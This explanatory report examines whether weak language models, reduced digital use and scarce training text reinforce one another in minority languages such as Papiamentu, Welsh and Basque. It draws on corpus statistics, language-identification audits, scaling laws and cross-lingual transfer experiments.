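# Feedback loops between weak language models, low digital use and scarce training text in minority languages

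## What is the feedback loop, and what must be true for it to operate?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to produce text from very large collections of it. They work best in the languages with the most published text, especially English, and worse in most of the world's 7,000 or so others. Several researchers argue that this gap reinforces itself. In their account, a language with little text gets a weak model, which leads its speakers to use another language or turn away from AI. They then write less in their own language, so the next model has even less text to learn from. The argument applies most to minority languages, those spoken alongside a larger language, because most of their speakers also use the larger language and can switch to it.

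### One conversation in Papiamentu

For *Beyond Bilingual*, Bush, Minnaar and colleagues (2026) had 42 students at the universities of Curaçao and Aruba hold two five-minute conversations with a chatbot between April and June 2026, one about their studies and one about local food and customs. One student wrote in Papiamentu, the Creole that most households on Curaçao speak, about liking hot dogs and cheese pastries. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to answer in the language of the latest message, but it replied in Spanish, and the student then wrote "Speak Papiamentu!" in English.

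Step 1 of the loop, in which scarce text produces a weak model, happened before the student typed anything. Developers train a model on a corpus, a collection of text that comes largely from the web. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model predicts each next token in the corpus, and the training procedure adjusts it after every error. Perhaps 250,000 to 350,000 people speak Papiamentu or its close Aruban counterpart, Papiamento, and the two have different spellings, so a corpus holds little text in either. It holds a lot of Spanish, which shares much of its vocabulary with Papiamentu, so it is not very surprising that a model slides from one into the other.

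The student's switch to English is step 2, in which a weak model turns speakers away. For step 3 to happen, the student would also have to write fewer posts, articles or comments in Papiamentu than they otherwise would have, so that less new text appears. In step 4, a developer gathers the next corpus, finds less Papiamentu in it, and trains the next model on it.

Nobody followed the student afterwards to look for steps 3 and 4. The accompanying survey suggests that the switch was typical of the group. Papiamentu or Papiamento was the language 83.3% named for friends and 73.8% for family, but 66.7% named English for AI, the only setting where English was the most common answer.

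### Minority languages and low-resource languages

A language is a minority language because of its position beside other languages, and low-resource because little machine-readable text or speech exists in it. Stanford (2025) illustrates the difference with Swahili, which has 200 million speakers but too little digitized material for models to learn from, and Welsh, which has far fewer speakers but good documentation. In European law, "minority" marks a protected status, which is separate from whether a model can learn the language. Gaspari, Gallagher and Way count more than 60 regional and minority languages under the European Charter for Regional or Minority Languages and the Charter of Fundamental Rights.

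"Low-resource" has no agreed threshold. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) reviews 150 research papers that use the term and finds it applied to languages that lack money and official standing, trained linguists, labelled data, software, or some mixture of these. Speaker numbers are a poor guide to digital support. Ethnologue, a catalogue of the world's languages, rates digital support for Cherokee, with around 2,000 speakers, above that for Kalaallisut, the official language of Greenland, with about 50,000. *BYOL* (2026), a framework for adding languages to existing models, sorts languages into four tiers based solely on how much usable text they have in large web collections. Only this narrow sense matters for step 1.

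The loop needs scarce training text, without which the model would not be weak, and speakers who have a second language to switch to. Speakers without one can only put up with the tool or stop using it. Soria points out in *What Is Digital Language Diversity and Why Should We Care?* that practically every speaker of a regional or minority language in Europe also speaks an official one, so a company that ignores the smaller language loses no customers. This lack of commercial incentive would keep tools poor even if the corpus were large.

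### Where the claim comes from

Khanna and Li (2025) write in *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* that poor performance by large language models (LLMs) "discourages speakers from using their languages digitally". In their account, people then produce less digital content, developers have less to train on, and performance drops again, so that "invisibility begets further invisibility". Khanna and Li did not observe this loop. They present it as an implication of their comparison of the online presence of 7,613 languages with their real-world strength. They concede that they have no data over time, so they cannot tell whether the gaps are widening or narrowing. They also cannot see private messaging, where a language that looks absent from the web may be in daily use.

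Soria described much the same circle before chatbots, when Google Translate covered ninety languages, with keyboards, spell-checkers and voice assistants in place of language models. In Soria's account, the circle can also work in the other direction. Once a language has good tools, people use it on their devices, developers use the resulting data to build better tools, and use spreads. If the vicious circle is real, outside help should lead to more than one round of improvement.

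*Societal Biases in Language Generation* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2021) argues that people are less likely to return to a translation tool or chatbot that fails them, so developers collect less feedback and data from them, and the tool stays poor for people like them. Sheng and colleagues credit the mechanism to Hashimoto and colleagues, who published a model of it in 2018.

Sheng and colleagues' loop resembles Khanna and Li's, but it relies on data that a company collects from its own users, such as corrections to a translation, whereas Khanna and Li's relies on text that speakers produce online. Speakers can stop one activity and continue the other, for example by keeping up a blog in the language after they stop correcting Google Translate, so evidence for one loop does little to support the other.

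Users may also keep using the tool and adapt to it. Bush and colleagues cite research by Choi and colleagues in which multilingual people avoided the languages they expected an assistant to mishandle, and changed how they spoke after a failure. This makes the problem hard for developers to see, because their logs then contain a smooth conversation in English and no sign of the language the person would have preferred.

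By 2024, a paper could state the claim in its introduction and support it with a citation. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) does this, stating that dominant languages "compound in strength" through digital use while smaller ones come under growing pressure. Chang (2026) is more careful in *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering*, which concerns Hakka, a Chinese language spoken alongside Mandarin in Taiwan. Chang divides the loop into separate propositions to be tested and adds that human correction, new data collection or a change in public support could interrupt it at several points.

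### What each step asserts

Step 1 is the claim that, other things being equal, a model does worse in a language when it has less text in that language to learn from. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (August 2026) makes this connection for the languages of low- and middle-income countries. Step 1 would be in doubt if models reached the same quality in scarce languages as in abundant ones through cross-lingual transfer, in which what a model learned from one language helps it in another, or if the gaps turned out to come from how developers cut text into tokens and test their models. Even if step 1 is true, the loop can fail if a model becomes good enough in a small language that its speakers stop noticing the difference in quality, because they then have no reason to switch to another language.

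Step 2 holds only if speakers choose English because the model is poor in their own language. Chang's proposition includes the necessary conditions. It concerns people who are able and initially willing to use the minority language, and it predicts that they will switch more when the tool performs worse, after allowing for proficiency, the task and earlier preferences.

The Caribbean study shows how hard this is to isolate. The chatbot opened every conversation in English, and the students do their university work largely in Dutch and English. Nine in ten already used AI daily or weekly, so they may have arrived with a habit, or with an expectation about what the chatbot could handle. The topic also mattered, at least for some. Among the 18 students who talked to GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, the combined share of messages in Papiamentu/o and Spanish rose from 2.8% to 22.4% when the conversation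 moved from studies to food and customs, although the model stayed the same. Among the 24 who talked to Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, the share hardly changed, from 23.9% to 24.5%. The researchers did not assign students to models at random, so the contrast between the two groups explains little. Step 2 would be refuted if a group of speakers kept to English after getting a model that was just as good in their own language, or kept to their own language however many mistakes the model made.

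Step 3 requires time spent with a chatbot in English to displace writing in the smaller language that would otherwise have appeared in public. If the chatbot replaces a web search that the person would have made in English anyway, use of the smaller language does not fall. If it replaces a message to a cousin in the smaller language, use falls, but the corpus is unaffected because it does not include private messages.

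Whether the loop operates also depends on who writes the text that models learn from. According to *Lost in Translation* (2023), a study of language models in languages other than English, the clean text available in low-resource languages often comes from Wikipedia, the Bible and parliamentary proceedings. Parliamentary clerks and Bible translators will keep working even if a chatbot makes grammatical errors, but Wikipedia's volunteers might stop. Step 3 would be wrong for a language whose speakers switched to English for AI but kept publishing as much in their own language as before.

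In step 4, the drop in writing carries over into the developers' next corpus. That corpus also depends on web crawlers, the software that guesses each page's language, the filters that discard poor text and the developers' decisions about how much of each language to include. A change in any of these can increase a language's presence in the corpus while its speakers write less, or reduce it while they write more. If corpora regularly changed independently of what speakers publish, step 4 would fail.

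The loop operates only if all four steps hold for the same language over the same years. Their effects multiply, so a single weak step means the loop has very little effect.

### Stopping, switching and abandoning

Accounts of the loop tend not to distinguish between three things a discouraged speaker might do: stop using AI, use AI in another language, or abandon their own language.

A speaker who stops using AI no longer gives the developer feedback, as Sheng and colleagues describe, but may keep writing in the language as before. In that case, their quitting does little harm to a corpus of public text.

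When people use AI in another language, as the Caribbean students did, they do one less thing in the smaller language. Soria gives the example of Irish speakers who had to use English with Siri, Apple's voice assistant. Soria calls this "digital diglossia", after the older term for communities that use one language at home and another for public or prestigious purposes. Whether this harms the smaller language is an open question. Chang would count only the extra switching caused by poor tools as a loss, because multilingual people also switch deliberately and for good reasons. *Digital linguistic sovereignty and Kazakh language policy in the digital environment* similarly allows that digital technology can sharpen competition between languages but can also let them settle into different niches without rivalry.

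When a community moves from its own language to another over years or generations, linguists call it language shift. It has strong causes unrelated to AI. Chang cites Wang and Peng, who used national surveys from 2004, 2011 and 2016 to trace the loss of Hakka in Taiwan to television, migration out of Hakka settlements and marriage outside the group. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so no one has yet observed a generation that grew up with it.

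One argument links weak chatbots to language shift. It goes back at least to Kornai's *Digital Language Death* (2013), which applied the classic warning signs of language loss to the internet: other languages take over whole functions, then young people lose respect for the language, then competence fades. On this view, a language that people can't use with chatbots has lost one more function, and the other losses may follow. Khanna and Li make the same argument, predicting that younger people will conclude that they need a dominant language to take part in the economy. They may be right, but this is a prediction about what parents will speak to their children, which can't be inferred from a language's share of the web.

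### What "shrinking" can mean

Published text mostly accumulates. Websites go offline and developers tighten their filters, but most of what people have already published in Papiamentu will still be there for the next corpus. So the falling use that Khanna and Li say "further reduces training data" seldom reduces the total amount of text. It can instead lower the language's share of all text, slow the growth of its text, make that text less current, and reduce the portion that people wrote themselves.

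To illustrate the difference, suppose a language has 100 million words online and its speakers add 10 million a year, while the whole web holds 100 billion words and grows by 20% a year. The language's share starts at 0.1%. The table shows its position five years later if speakers keep writing at the same rate, and if the loop halves their output.

| After five years | Speakers write as before | Speakers write half as much |
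|---|---|---|
| Total text | 150 million words | 125 million words |
| New text per year | 10 million words | 5 million words |
| Share of all text | 0.060% | 0.050% |
| Part written in the last five years | 33% | 20% |

The total grows in both columns while the share falls, and about four-fifths of the fall in share in the right-hand column would have happened anyway because the rest of the web grew faster. *Lost in Translation* describes the gap in raw digitized text between English and low-resource languages as growing "exponentially greater by the day", but this is a statement about relative size, and such a gap can widen even if no speakers change their behaviour. The rate of growth and the freshness of the text reflect the loop more directly, because a language whose speakers write less has fewer texts with recent words and events.

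The share of the corpus written by people can fall while everything else rises. If websites added 75 million words of machine translation to the right-hand column, the corpus would reach 200 million words, double its starting size, but people would have written 62.5% of it. Fortune (2025) reported the worry that such AI-generated text could pollute the data of low-resource languages. The line between human and machine text is also blurring in news writing. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) tracks words that chatbots overuse, such as the equivalents of "emphasize" and "innovative", in the news. After the release of ChatGPT, these words became more common in most of the 34 languages, while matched ordinary words did not. The finding is a correlation, and journalists may have picked up the words from one another. Whatever the cause, as Chang concedes, it may be hard to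 tell reliably whether people, a machine or both wrote a text.

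## How much text exists in small languages, and how much of it reaches a model?

Most counts of text by language begin with Common Crawl, a non-profit foundation that regularly copies a large part of the public web and gives the copies away. In *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) took 96 of these snapshots, dating from summer 2013 to April 2024, and sorted the non-English pages by language. After cleaning, they had 5 billion documents. EleutherAI's *Language Data Visualization* estimates that FineWeb, the English counterpart, contains 11.5 trillion words. The Faroese part of FineWeb2 contains 95 million, according to its catalogue entry, *FineWeb-2-fao*. The table compares such counts with rough numbers of speakers.

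| Language | Speakers | Words in the corpus | Words per speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.5 billion | 11.5 trillion | 7,700 |
| Swahili | 200 million | 570 million | 3 |
| Javanese | 69 million | 500 million at most | 7 at most |
| Yoruba | 45 million | 500 million at most | 11 at most |
| Somali | 25 million | 500 million at most | 20 at most |
| Basque | 800,000 | 712 million | 900 |
| Welsh | 540,000 | 523 million | 970 |
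| Icelandic | 320,000 | 1.7 billion | 5,300 |
| Faroese | 70,000 | 95 million | 1,400 |

FineWeb2's 80 largest languages don't include Javanese, Yoruba or Somali, so we can only put an upper limit on their word counts. The smallest of the 80 has 2.39 gigabytes of text. Welsh has 523 million words in 2.5 gigabytes, so the three languages can't have much more than 500 million words each.

The speaker numbers in the table are less reliable than the text figures. Those for Icelandic and Javanese come from Khanna and Li, and the one for Somali comes from *SomaliWeb v1* (2026). The others are round estimates. Some, such as the 200 million for Swahili, include second-language speakers, and EleutherAI warns that its own two sources of speaker numbers differ in whether they count them. Still, Icelandic has more than 700 times as much text per speaker as Javanese, and no plausible correction would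 close that gap. Large languages can also have little text for their number of speakers. Hindi has 11.2 billion words in FineWeb2, fewer than the 14.8 billion for Slovak, which has about five million speakers.

Per head, Icelandic is not far behind English. A model learns from the total, though, and there English has nearly 6,800 times as much.

FineWeb2 thins out quickly beyond its 80 largest languages. It covers 1,868 combinations of language and script, but only 203 have at least 10,000 documents, and 642 have 100 or fewer. In *Finetuning a Kalaallisut-English machine translation system using web-crawled data*, Jones (2022) crawled about 30 multilingual websites for Greenlandic (Kalaallisut) and collected 93,000 sentences, which were too few and too noisy to improve an existing translation system. Word counts understate the amount of Greenlandic text somewhat because the language is polysynthetic,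 so a single word can express what takes a whole sentence in English.

### Sorting languages by their data

Before corpora of this breadth existed, researchers ranked languages by whatever data they could find. In a 2013 study, Kornai sorted 8,426 languages into four tiers of digital life and estimated that only about 5% of the world's languages were likely to become properly established online. Kornai also found that "heritage" languages, which people document on the internet but don't use there to talk to one another, had very little chance of moving up, however much documentation anyone added.

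*The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion in the NLP World* (Joshi and colleagues, 2020) introduced the six resource classes that the field still uses. The classes cover about 2,500 languages and are based on how much labelled and unlabelled text each language has. Labelled text is text to which people have added answers or grammatical tags, and the paper used Wikipedia as a proxy for unlabelled text. Class 5 contained seven languages with plenty of both, including English, Mandarin and Spanish, while Class 0 contained more than 2,000 languages with practically nothing. The classes in between separate languages with a lot of unlabelled text and few labels from those with a little of each. Penedo and colleagues used the classes to choose a range of test languages for FineWeb2.

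Wikipedia is an unreliable measure of how much text exists in a small language, because an edition can depend on a handful of volunteers. *Kalaallisut (kal)*, an undated data sheet on Greenlandic, lists 13 active users for the Greenlandic Wikipedia. Newer rankings use web text directly and are about as uneven as those based on Wikipedia. *DCAD-2000* (2025), a corpus of 2,282 languages, has 155 of them in its high and medium categories.

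Khanna and Li's comparison of 7,613 languages rests on two scores for each. Vitality combines the number of first-language speakers with a rating of how far each generation passes the language on. "Digitality" combines its presence in Common Crawl, in Wikipedia, on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and in a catalogue of language archives. They report splitting the languages at the median of each score, which produces four groups:

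| Group | Offline strength | Online presence | Share of languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongholds | above median | above median | 33% |
| Digital Echoes | below | above | 6% |
| Invisible Giants | above | below | 27% |
| Fading Voices | below | below | 36% |

The shares add up to 102%, which rounding can't explain. More seriously, no more than half of the languages can lie above a median, but Strongholds and Invisible Giants together make up 60%. Khanna and Li elsewhere describe the dividing lines as the zero points of their scores, so they may have split the languages at the average. Either way, the boundary depends on the other languages in the sample and doesn't show how much text a model needs.

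The study's headline claim is that the 27%, about 2,000 languages "with millions of speakers", are missing from training data. If this means millions each, it can't be right, because Ethnologue counts only about 400 languages with a million or more first-language speakers, and roughly half of all languages have fewer than 10,000. A language with a few tens of thousands of speakers that children still learn could well count as an Invisible Giant. Later, Khanna and Li describe the 2,000 as "collectively spoken by millions", which is true but a much weaker claim.

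Khanna and Li's measure of online presence is also limited by its language-detection software. They identified the languages in a November 2023 Common Crawl release with fastText and CLD3, two programs that guess a page's language. According to Penedo and colleagues, the common version of fastText has labels for 176 languages and CLD3 for 107. If Khanna and Li used those versions, more than 7,000 of their languages would have scored zero in Common Crawl even if it contained text in them. The paper's opening contrast between Javanese and Icelandic holds up well against FineWeb2, but its figure of 2,000 languages is less trustworthy.

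### From web page to corpus

How closely a corpus follows what speakers write (step 4 of the loop) depends on what happens to each page before it reaches the model.

Crawlers miss pages behind a login, and owners of public websites can ask them to stay away. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) points out that more owners are doing so, most often for the better and more widely used sources. Researchers are no longer allowed to use JW300, for example, a collection of text from the Jehovah's Witnesses website that included many languages with little other text.

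Software then predicts the language of each remaining page. The programs fast enough for billions of pages compare short runs of letters with those in sample texts, and they can only assign languages for which they have samples. Pages in any other language are discarded or mislabeled. Penedo and colleagues chose the identifier GlotLID because it has 1,880 labels, even though an older one with 176 produced slightly better training data for some of the lower-resource languages they tested.

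Even a very low error rate in language identification can ruin a small corpus. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues found that GlotLID gives a particular language's label to 0.006% of text in other languages, on average over 1,351 languages. Suppose a small language has 10,000 genuine pages in a crawl of a billion. That rate would add about 60,000 pages in other languages, so six out of every seven pages in its corpus would be in the wrong language. In a real crawl, the errors cluster where a small language resembles a large one, and Penedo and colleagues found that text from the larger relative sometimes made up more than 90% of the smaller one's corpus. To filter it out, they listed words for each language that are common in it and rare elsewhere. In about a third of the languages, more than 10% of documents contained none of these words, and for those languages they removed such documents unless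 the web address pointed to the language.

Language identification is also circular. To recognise a language, a program needs text already labelled as being in that language, and for most languages with any labelled text, that text is a translation of the Bible. A program trained only on scripture in a language is good at finding more scripture but much worse at finding other kinds of text, such as posts on a football forum. In FineWeb2, 1,320 of the 1,868 combinations of language and script (about 70%) get more than half their documents from Bible or Wikipedia sites. This is partly because little else exists online in many of these languages, and partly because the identifier would not recognise much else. The corpus alone can't show how much each cause contributes.

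The usual tests don't show this, because they too consist of clean or religious text. On Bible text, GlotLID has an F1 score of 93 over the 927 languages it covers. (F1 runs up to 100, and falls when a program misses text in a language or labels other text as that language.) On CommonLID, for which more than 80 volunteers marked up ordinary web text in 109 languages, GlotLID scores 68.6 over the 96 languages it covers. The feedback loop affects even this test. Finding small languages by reading random web pages would take too long, so the volunteers checked text that existing identifiers and corpora had already sorted by language, and at some of the project's online events speakers had few documents to label. Large language models did not solve the problem in these tests. On African languages, OpenAI's GPT-5, since superseded, scored 66.6 against GlotLID's 90.6, though the test material overlapped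 with GlotLID's training data.

If a blog in colloquial Javanese never gets a Javanese label, it doesn't contribute to the feedback loop, because the Javanese corpus stays the same whether its author stops writing or writes twice as much.

Identifiers report their confidence in each guess, and developers drop pages below a cut-off. Earlier corpora set one value for every language, such as 0.7. Penedo and colleagues set it separately for each, at

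max{0.3, min{0.9, median − standard deviation}},

where the median and standard deviation are those of the confidence scores for that language's pages. In words, the cut-off is one standard deviation below the median, but never lower than 0.3 or higher than 0.9. They arrived at the formula by training small models on differently filtered data. Russian did best with a cut-off above 0.8. Swahili did best around 0.3, and even that removed almost 65% of the documents with a Swahili label.

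Quality filters come next. One common rule discards documents that lack a language's most frequent words, like "the" in English, on the assumption that they are menus or gibberish. Penedo and colleagues generated the word lists automatically from reference texts, including Wikipedia, and for some languages much of the list was in English because the reference text contained so much English. They corrected for this, but without a correction, such a filter would keep English pages and discard good ones in the small language.

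Deduplication, which removes near-identical copies, probably does the least harm. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes a European corpus of 30 trillion tokens in nearly 200 languages. For the previous version, the team removed copies only within each crawl or collection. For this one, they compared documents across the whole corpus in every language except English, Russian and Chinese. The proportion of unique passages rose from 52% to 73% on average, with larger gains in small and medium-sized languages. The number of languages in which Wikipedia supplied at least a quarter of the documents fell from more than 20 to seven. Religious text was harder to reduce, and biblical websites still supplied over half the documents in up to 25 languages.

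### What people found when they read the corpora

For *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021), 51 volunteers read samples of up to 100 lines from each of 205 single-language collections in five web corpora. Less than half of the sample was usable in 87 of the collections, including 15 where none of it was. In a corpus called mC4, much of the text labelled Shona was Kinyarwanda and much of the text labelled Hawaiian was Twi, a language of Ghana, apparently because the language identifier had no label for the real language and assigned the label of a similar-looking one.

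These shares don't apply to web corpora as a whole, because Kreutzer and colleagues deliberately concentrated on the smallest languages. But they explain why few people had noticed the problem. The usable share of mC4 text was 72% with every language weighted equally but 93% with every sentence weighted equally, because more than 63% of its sentences are in eight large languages whose text is almost all usable.

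Cleaning the worst collections afterwards with a stronger language identifier raised their median usable share from 13.8% to 43.9%, but discarded 77.5% of the good sentences. The Lingala collection went from 8% to 80% usable while shrinking from 22,000 sentences to 3,000.

Newer corpora are better, at least in the languages that somebody has checked. Oepen and colleagues had fluent speakers read samples in 23 languages, and for 18 of them the estimated share of text in the wrong language was at most 4%, even at the top of the margin of error. The range for Yoruba was 4% to 11%. In Asturian, 19% to 31% of the documents were in another language, often Spanish. Bosnian was the worst, at 66% to 75%, because the language identifier had no label for Serbian in the Latin alphabet and labeled most of that text Bosnian. This repeats the Shona mistake four years later, among languages with millions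 of speakers.

FineWeb2's 80 largest languages include Middle High German, the German of roughly 1050 to 1500, with 506 million words, nearly as many as Welsh. That much medieval German can hardly exist, so most of the text is presumably mislabelled.

The smallest languages have gained least. *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn* (2026), an audit of corpora for Lombard, a group of dialects in northern Italy and Switzerland, concludes that the web-scraped ones consist almost entirely of noise, other languages and repeated boilerplate. Many languages have had no such check. Several large multilingual corpora include Somali text, but according to *SomaliWeb v1*, nobody had previously published a separate, documented Somali corpus for pretraining, so developers could not easily check what a given model's Somali training data contained.

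Even for a language in good shape, such as Basque, the total varies widely between corpora. Oepen and colleagues, using one tokenizer throughout, found 1.5 billion tokens of Basque in FineWeb2, 2.0 billion in the previous version of their own corpus and 3.2 billion in the new one, for which they started from much more raw material and changed several processing steps. MADLAD-400, a Google corpus from 2023, also has 1.5 billion, but Basque makes up 0.05% of its non-English text, against 0.02% in the new corpus. The amount is thus roughly twice as large in the new corpus and the share about half, and neither difference is much evidence of how much Basque speakers are writing. If they published a tenth less next year, the developers' own choices would hide the effect on the next corpus. Step 4 may well operate over decades, but the pipeline matters more from one model to the next.

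### Why speaker numbers predict so little

People mostly write in the language in which they went to school. Egyptians speak Egyptian Arabic at home but learn to read and write in Standard Arabic, and FineWeb2 has 95 times as much Standard Arabic as Egyptian. Other countries also produce Standard Arabic text, and the two varieties are hard enough to separate that CommonLID volunteers sometimes gave the same line both labels, but neither fact comes close to explaining the gap. A large community whose spoken language is secure can still produce almost no text in it.

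Inconsistent spelling also makes a small corpus effectively smaller, because software that works on letter patterns treats two spellings of a word as different words. Lombard has several competing spelling conventions, and *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn* found that even the carefully curated collections mix them and contain almost no text in the eastern varieties.

People whose keyboards make their own script awkward to type often use Latin letters, and software handles the resulting text poorly. In one of the corpora that Kreutzer and colleagues read, the sample of Urdu in its usual script was 100% correct, but the collection labelled as Urdu in Latin letters was 0.5% correct.

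Public funding also adds to the supply of text. The largest source for the Icelandic model in *A Warm Start and a Clean Crawled Corpus* (2022) was a curated national collection of edited text, with 1,388 million tokens against 824 million from the cleaned web crawl. Inuktitut, a relative of Greenlandic spoken in Arctic Canada, has a parallel corpus of more than a million sentence pairs because Nunavut's legislature has published its proceedings in Inuktitut and English since 1999, according to *Neural Polysynthetic Language Modelling* (2020). That is over ten times the number of Greenlandic sentences that Jones collected, although Jones's crawl of 30 websites doesn't cover everything written in Greenland.

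Khanna and Li link such differences to colonialism. In their data, even small European languages tend to have more text online than their speaker numbers would suggest, while much of Africa has less, which they attribute to long investment in Europe and a lack of it in Africa. This fits the table above, where every African language has fewer words than Basque. But the pattern doesn't show how much of the difference is due to colonial rule and how much to income, schooling or internet access, which also differ between the two regions.

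Finally, much of what people say and write never becomes public text. Many languages with strong oral traditions have little writing, and others are widely used in voice messages and chat groups. Where a language is used mainly in speech and private chat, a poor chatbot can't do much to reduce the text available to crawlers, because speakers already publish little.

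## How does a shortage of text make a model worse in a language?

The more text in a language a model is pretrained on, the better it gets at that language, but each extra page helps less than the one before. Each missing page therefore does the most harm in languages with little text.

### The scaling law

Researchers measure how badly a model predicts text with a number called the loss. For each token in a test text, they take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually comes next, and compute minus its logarithm. The loss is the average of these values, so lower is better. It falls along a smooth curve as models and corpora grow, and researchers call the formula for this curve a scaling law. The best-known version comes from a 2022 paper by Hoffmann and colleagues:

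L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the error that even a perfect model would make, because no model can predict every word. The middle term is the error from the model being too small, and the last term is the error from having too little text. The exponents α and β set how fast these two errors shrink as N and D grow.

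Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 training experiments on models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters, and fitted the law separately to six languages. With the constants written out, their result for English is

L = 0.67 + 483/N^0.41 + 3,828/D^0.41

The MADLAD-400 corpus holds 2.8 trillion English tokens. That number to the power 0.41 is about 127,000, so the error from too little text is 3,828/127,000, or 0.03. For a language that behaves just like English but has a thousandth of the text, 2.8 billion tokens, the same calculation gives 3,828/7,500, or 0.51, which is 17 times as much. A model with 2 billion parameters has an error of 0.07 from its limited size in both cases, and its total loss is 0.77 with the full English corpus and 1.26 with the small one.

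A bigger model can't fix this, because even an infinitely large one would remove only the 0.07. Halving the 0.51 would take 5.4 times as much text in the language.

The calculation extrapolates well beyond the experiments, and the exponent differs between languages:

| Language | Tokens in the corpus | Exponent β | Error from too little text, if the corpus shrank to a thousandth |
|---|---|---|---|
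| English | 2.8 trillion | 0.41 | 17 times as large |
| Russian | 705 billion | 0.63 | 78 times |
| French | 363 billion | 0.64 | 83 times |
| Chinese | 125 billion | 0.46 | 24 times |
| Hindi | 7.9 billion | 0.39 | 15 times |
| Swahili | 770 million | 0.26 | 6 times |

The fitted floor of zero for Swahili in the last row is probably there because the experiments had too little Swahili to separate the floor from the other terms. Taken literally, it would mean that a good enough model could predict Swahili perfectly. The row is therefore not good evidence that scarcity does little harm in Swahili. The exponents also depend on the set-up. For English, β rises from 0.41 to 0.63 when the token vocabulary has to cover many languages. Longpre and colleagues stress that the curves for the six languages run nearly parallel. So the form of the law is well supported, but the factor of 17 is a rough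 guide.

We can also use the law to estimate roughly how much a fall in writing harms a model. In the invented example in the first section, a language whose speakers halved their output for five years ended up with 125 million words instead of 150 million. With the English exponent, that makes the error from too little text about 8% larger. The effect is small because text accumulates.

### Reading the same text again

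A developer who runs out of text in a language can have the model read it again. A second reading is worth almost as much as new text, but later ones are worth less and less. Longpre and colleagues describe this with a formula for the effective amount of text. If a language has U different tokens and the model reads D in total, then for D greater than U the effective amount is

U × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(D/U − 1)))/λ]

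where λ is a number fitted to the experiments. However often the model rereads the text, the result never exceeds U × (1 + 1/λ). If λ were 0.5, for example, endless rereading would be worth three copies of the corpus at most.

Too much repetition harms a model, because it starts to memorise passages instead of learning patterns. In *Mix, Don't Tune*, Jeha, Sedova and colleagues (2026) simulated a scarce language by using only 200 million tokens of Arabic, which has about 55 billion in FineWeb2. They trained models of 150 million to 1.43 billion parameters, repeating this text up to 100 times, and tested them on school-level science questions machine-translated into Arabic, each with four possible answers. The models trained only on Arabic scored about 30% to 34% whatever their size, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

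### What a model gets from other languages

Jeha and colleagues then mixed English into the same 200 million tokens of Arabic. At the largest size, the best model scored 41.4%. They express the gain as a multiplier, which is how many times as much Arabic an Arabic-only model would need to do as well. On the science questions, the multiplier was 2.0 for a model with 380 million parameters and 8.1 for one with 1.43 billion. On the loss, it rose only from 2.1 to 3.2. Mixing in English didn't help at the smallest size.

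Their explanation is that English gives the model fresh text, so it memorises less of the Arabic, and also supplies facts that 200 million tokens of Arabic don't contain. The loss on Arabic text mostly reflects the first effect, while results on the science questions reflect both. If they are right, a model can become knowledgeable in a small language much faster than it becomes good at writing it. For writing, more Arabic was still better than added English, since 2.5 times as much Arabic gave a lower loss than any amount of English at the larger sizes.

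The experiment probably slightly overstates how well the method would work for languages with little text. Arabic text was scarce only because the researchers limited it, and they had clean text and a ready-made tokenizer, which may not exist for such languages. But English and Arabic are unrelated and use different scripts, so the method might help more when a language has a close relative with plenty of text.

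In *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?* (2023), Chang, Arnett and colleagues tested whether adding text from similar languages helps a model more than adding text from dissimilar ones. They trained over 10,000 small models covering 252 languages. For each language, they combined one million tokens of its own text with text from either the ten most similar or the ten least similar languages. Adding 100 million tokens from similar languages helped as much as having 33% more text in the language itself, compared with 22% for dissimilar languages. The gain was smaller when they added a billion tokens.

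Related languages help because a model can apply what it learns from one to another. If it has learned from Spanish that adjectives usually follow nouns and agree with them, it has a head start on Catalan. Chang and colleagues found that similarity of grammar accounted for 24.2% of the differences in how much languages gained. Adding geographical closeness and shared vocabulary raised the figure only to 26.4%.

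Longpre and colleagues got a different ranking with bigger models. They measured how much text a model trained half on one language and half on another needs to match a model trained on one of them alone. A score of zero means that the second language made no difference, and a negative score means that it hindered learning. Language pairs averaged −0.23 if they shared a script and −0.39 if they didn't. Sharing a language family also helped, but less. They suggest that languages with the same script can share tokens. Chang and colleagues' models kept a separate tokenizer for the language under test, which may be why shared vocabulary mattered so little in their results.

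Both averages are negative. At 2 billion parameters, a second language hurt more often than it helped, and Urdu and Pashto did worse alongside every other language in the study. The scores improved as models grew. The pairs that helped were mostly closely related languages, such as Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese, or Indonesian and Malay. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages. Longpre and colleagues measured only 80 of the pairs directly and estimated the others.

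Knowledge transferred from English can hide a severe shortage of text in another language. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* cites 2023 OpenAI results in which GPT-4 answered 85.5% of a set of exam questions correctly in English and 77.5% in Welsh, although FineWeb2 has about 22,000 times fewer words of Welsh than its counterpart has of English. The scaling law for a single language would not predict a gap of only eight points. But the questions were multiple-choice, so the model could use knowledge it had learned in English and did not have to write any Welsh.

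### Competition for room in the model

All the languages in a model's training corpus share a fixed number of parameters. Past some point, adding languages makes the model worse in those it already covers. Researchers call this the curse of multilinguality.

The curse of multilinguality mainly affects languages with a lot of text. When Chang and colleagues took languages with a billion tokens of their own and added a billion tokens from ten others, performance in the original language fell as much as if they had removed 63% of its text. In their smallest models, it fell as much as if they had removed 88%. The curse weakens as models grow, though, and their largest model had only 45 million parameters.

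Longpre and colleagues put the number of languages, K, into the scaling law:

L = E + A × K^0.11/N^α + B × K^(−0.04)/D^β

Here D is the number of tokens in the language being tested. Adding languages increases the error from the model's limited size, as the positive exponent shows, and slightly reduces the error from too little text through transfer, as the negative exponent shows. With four times as many languages, the first error rises by about 16% and the second falls by about 5%.

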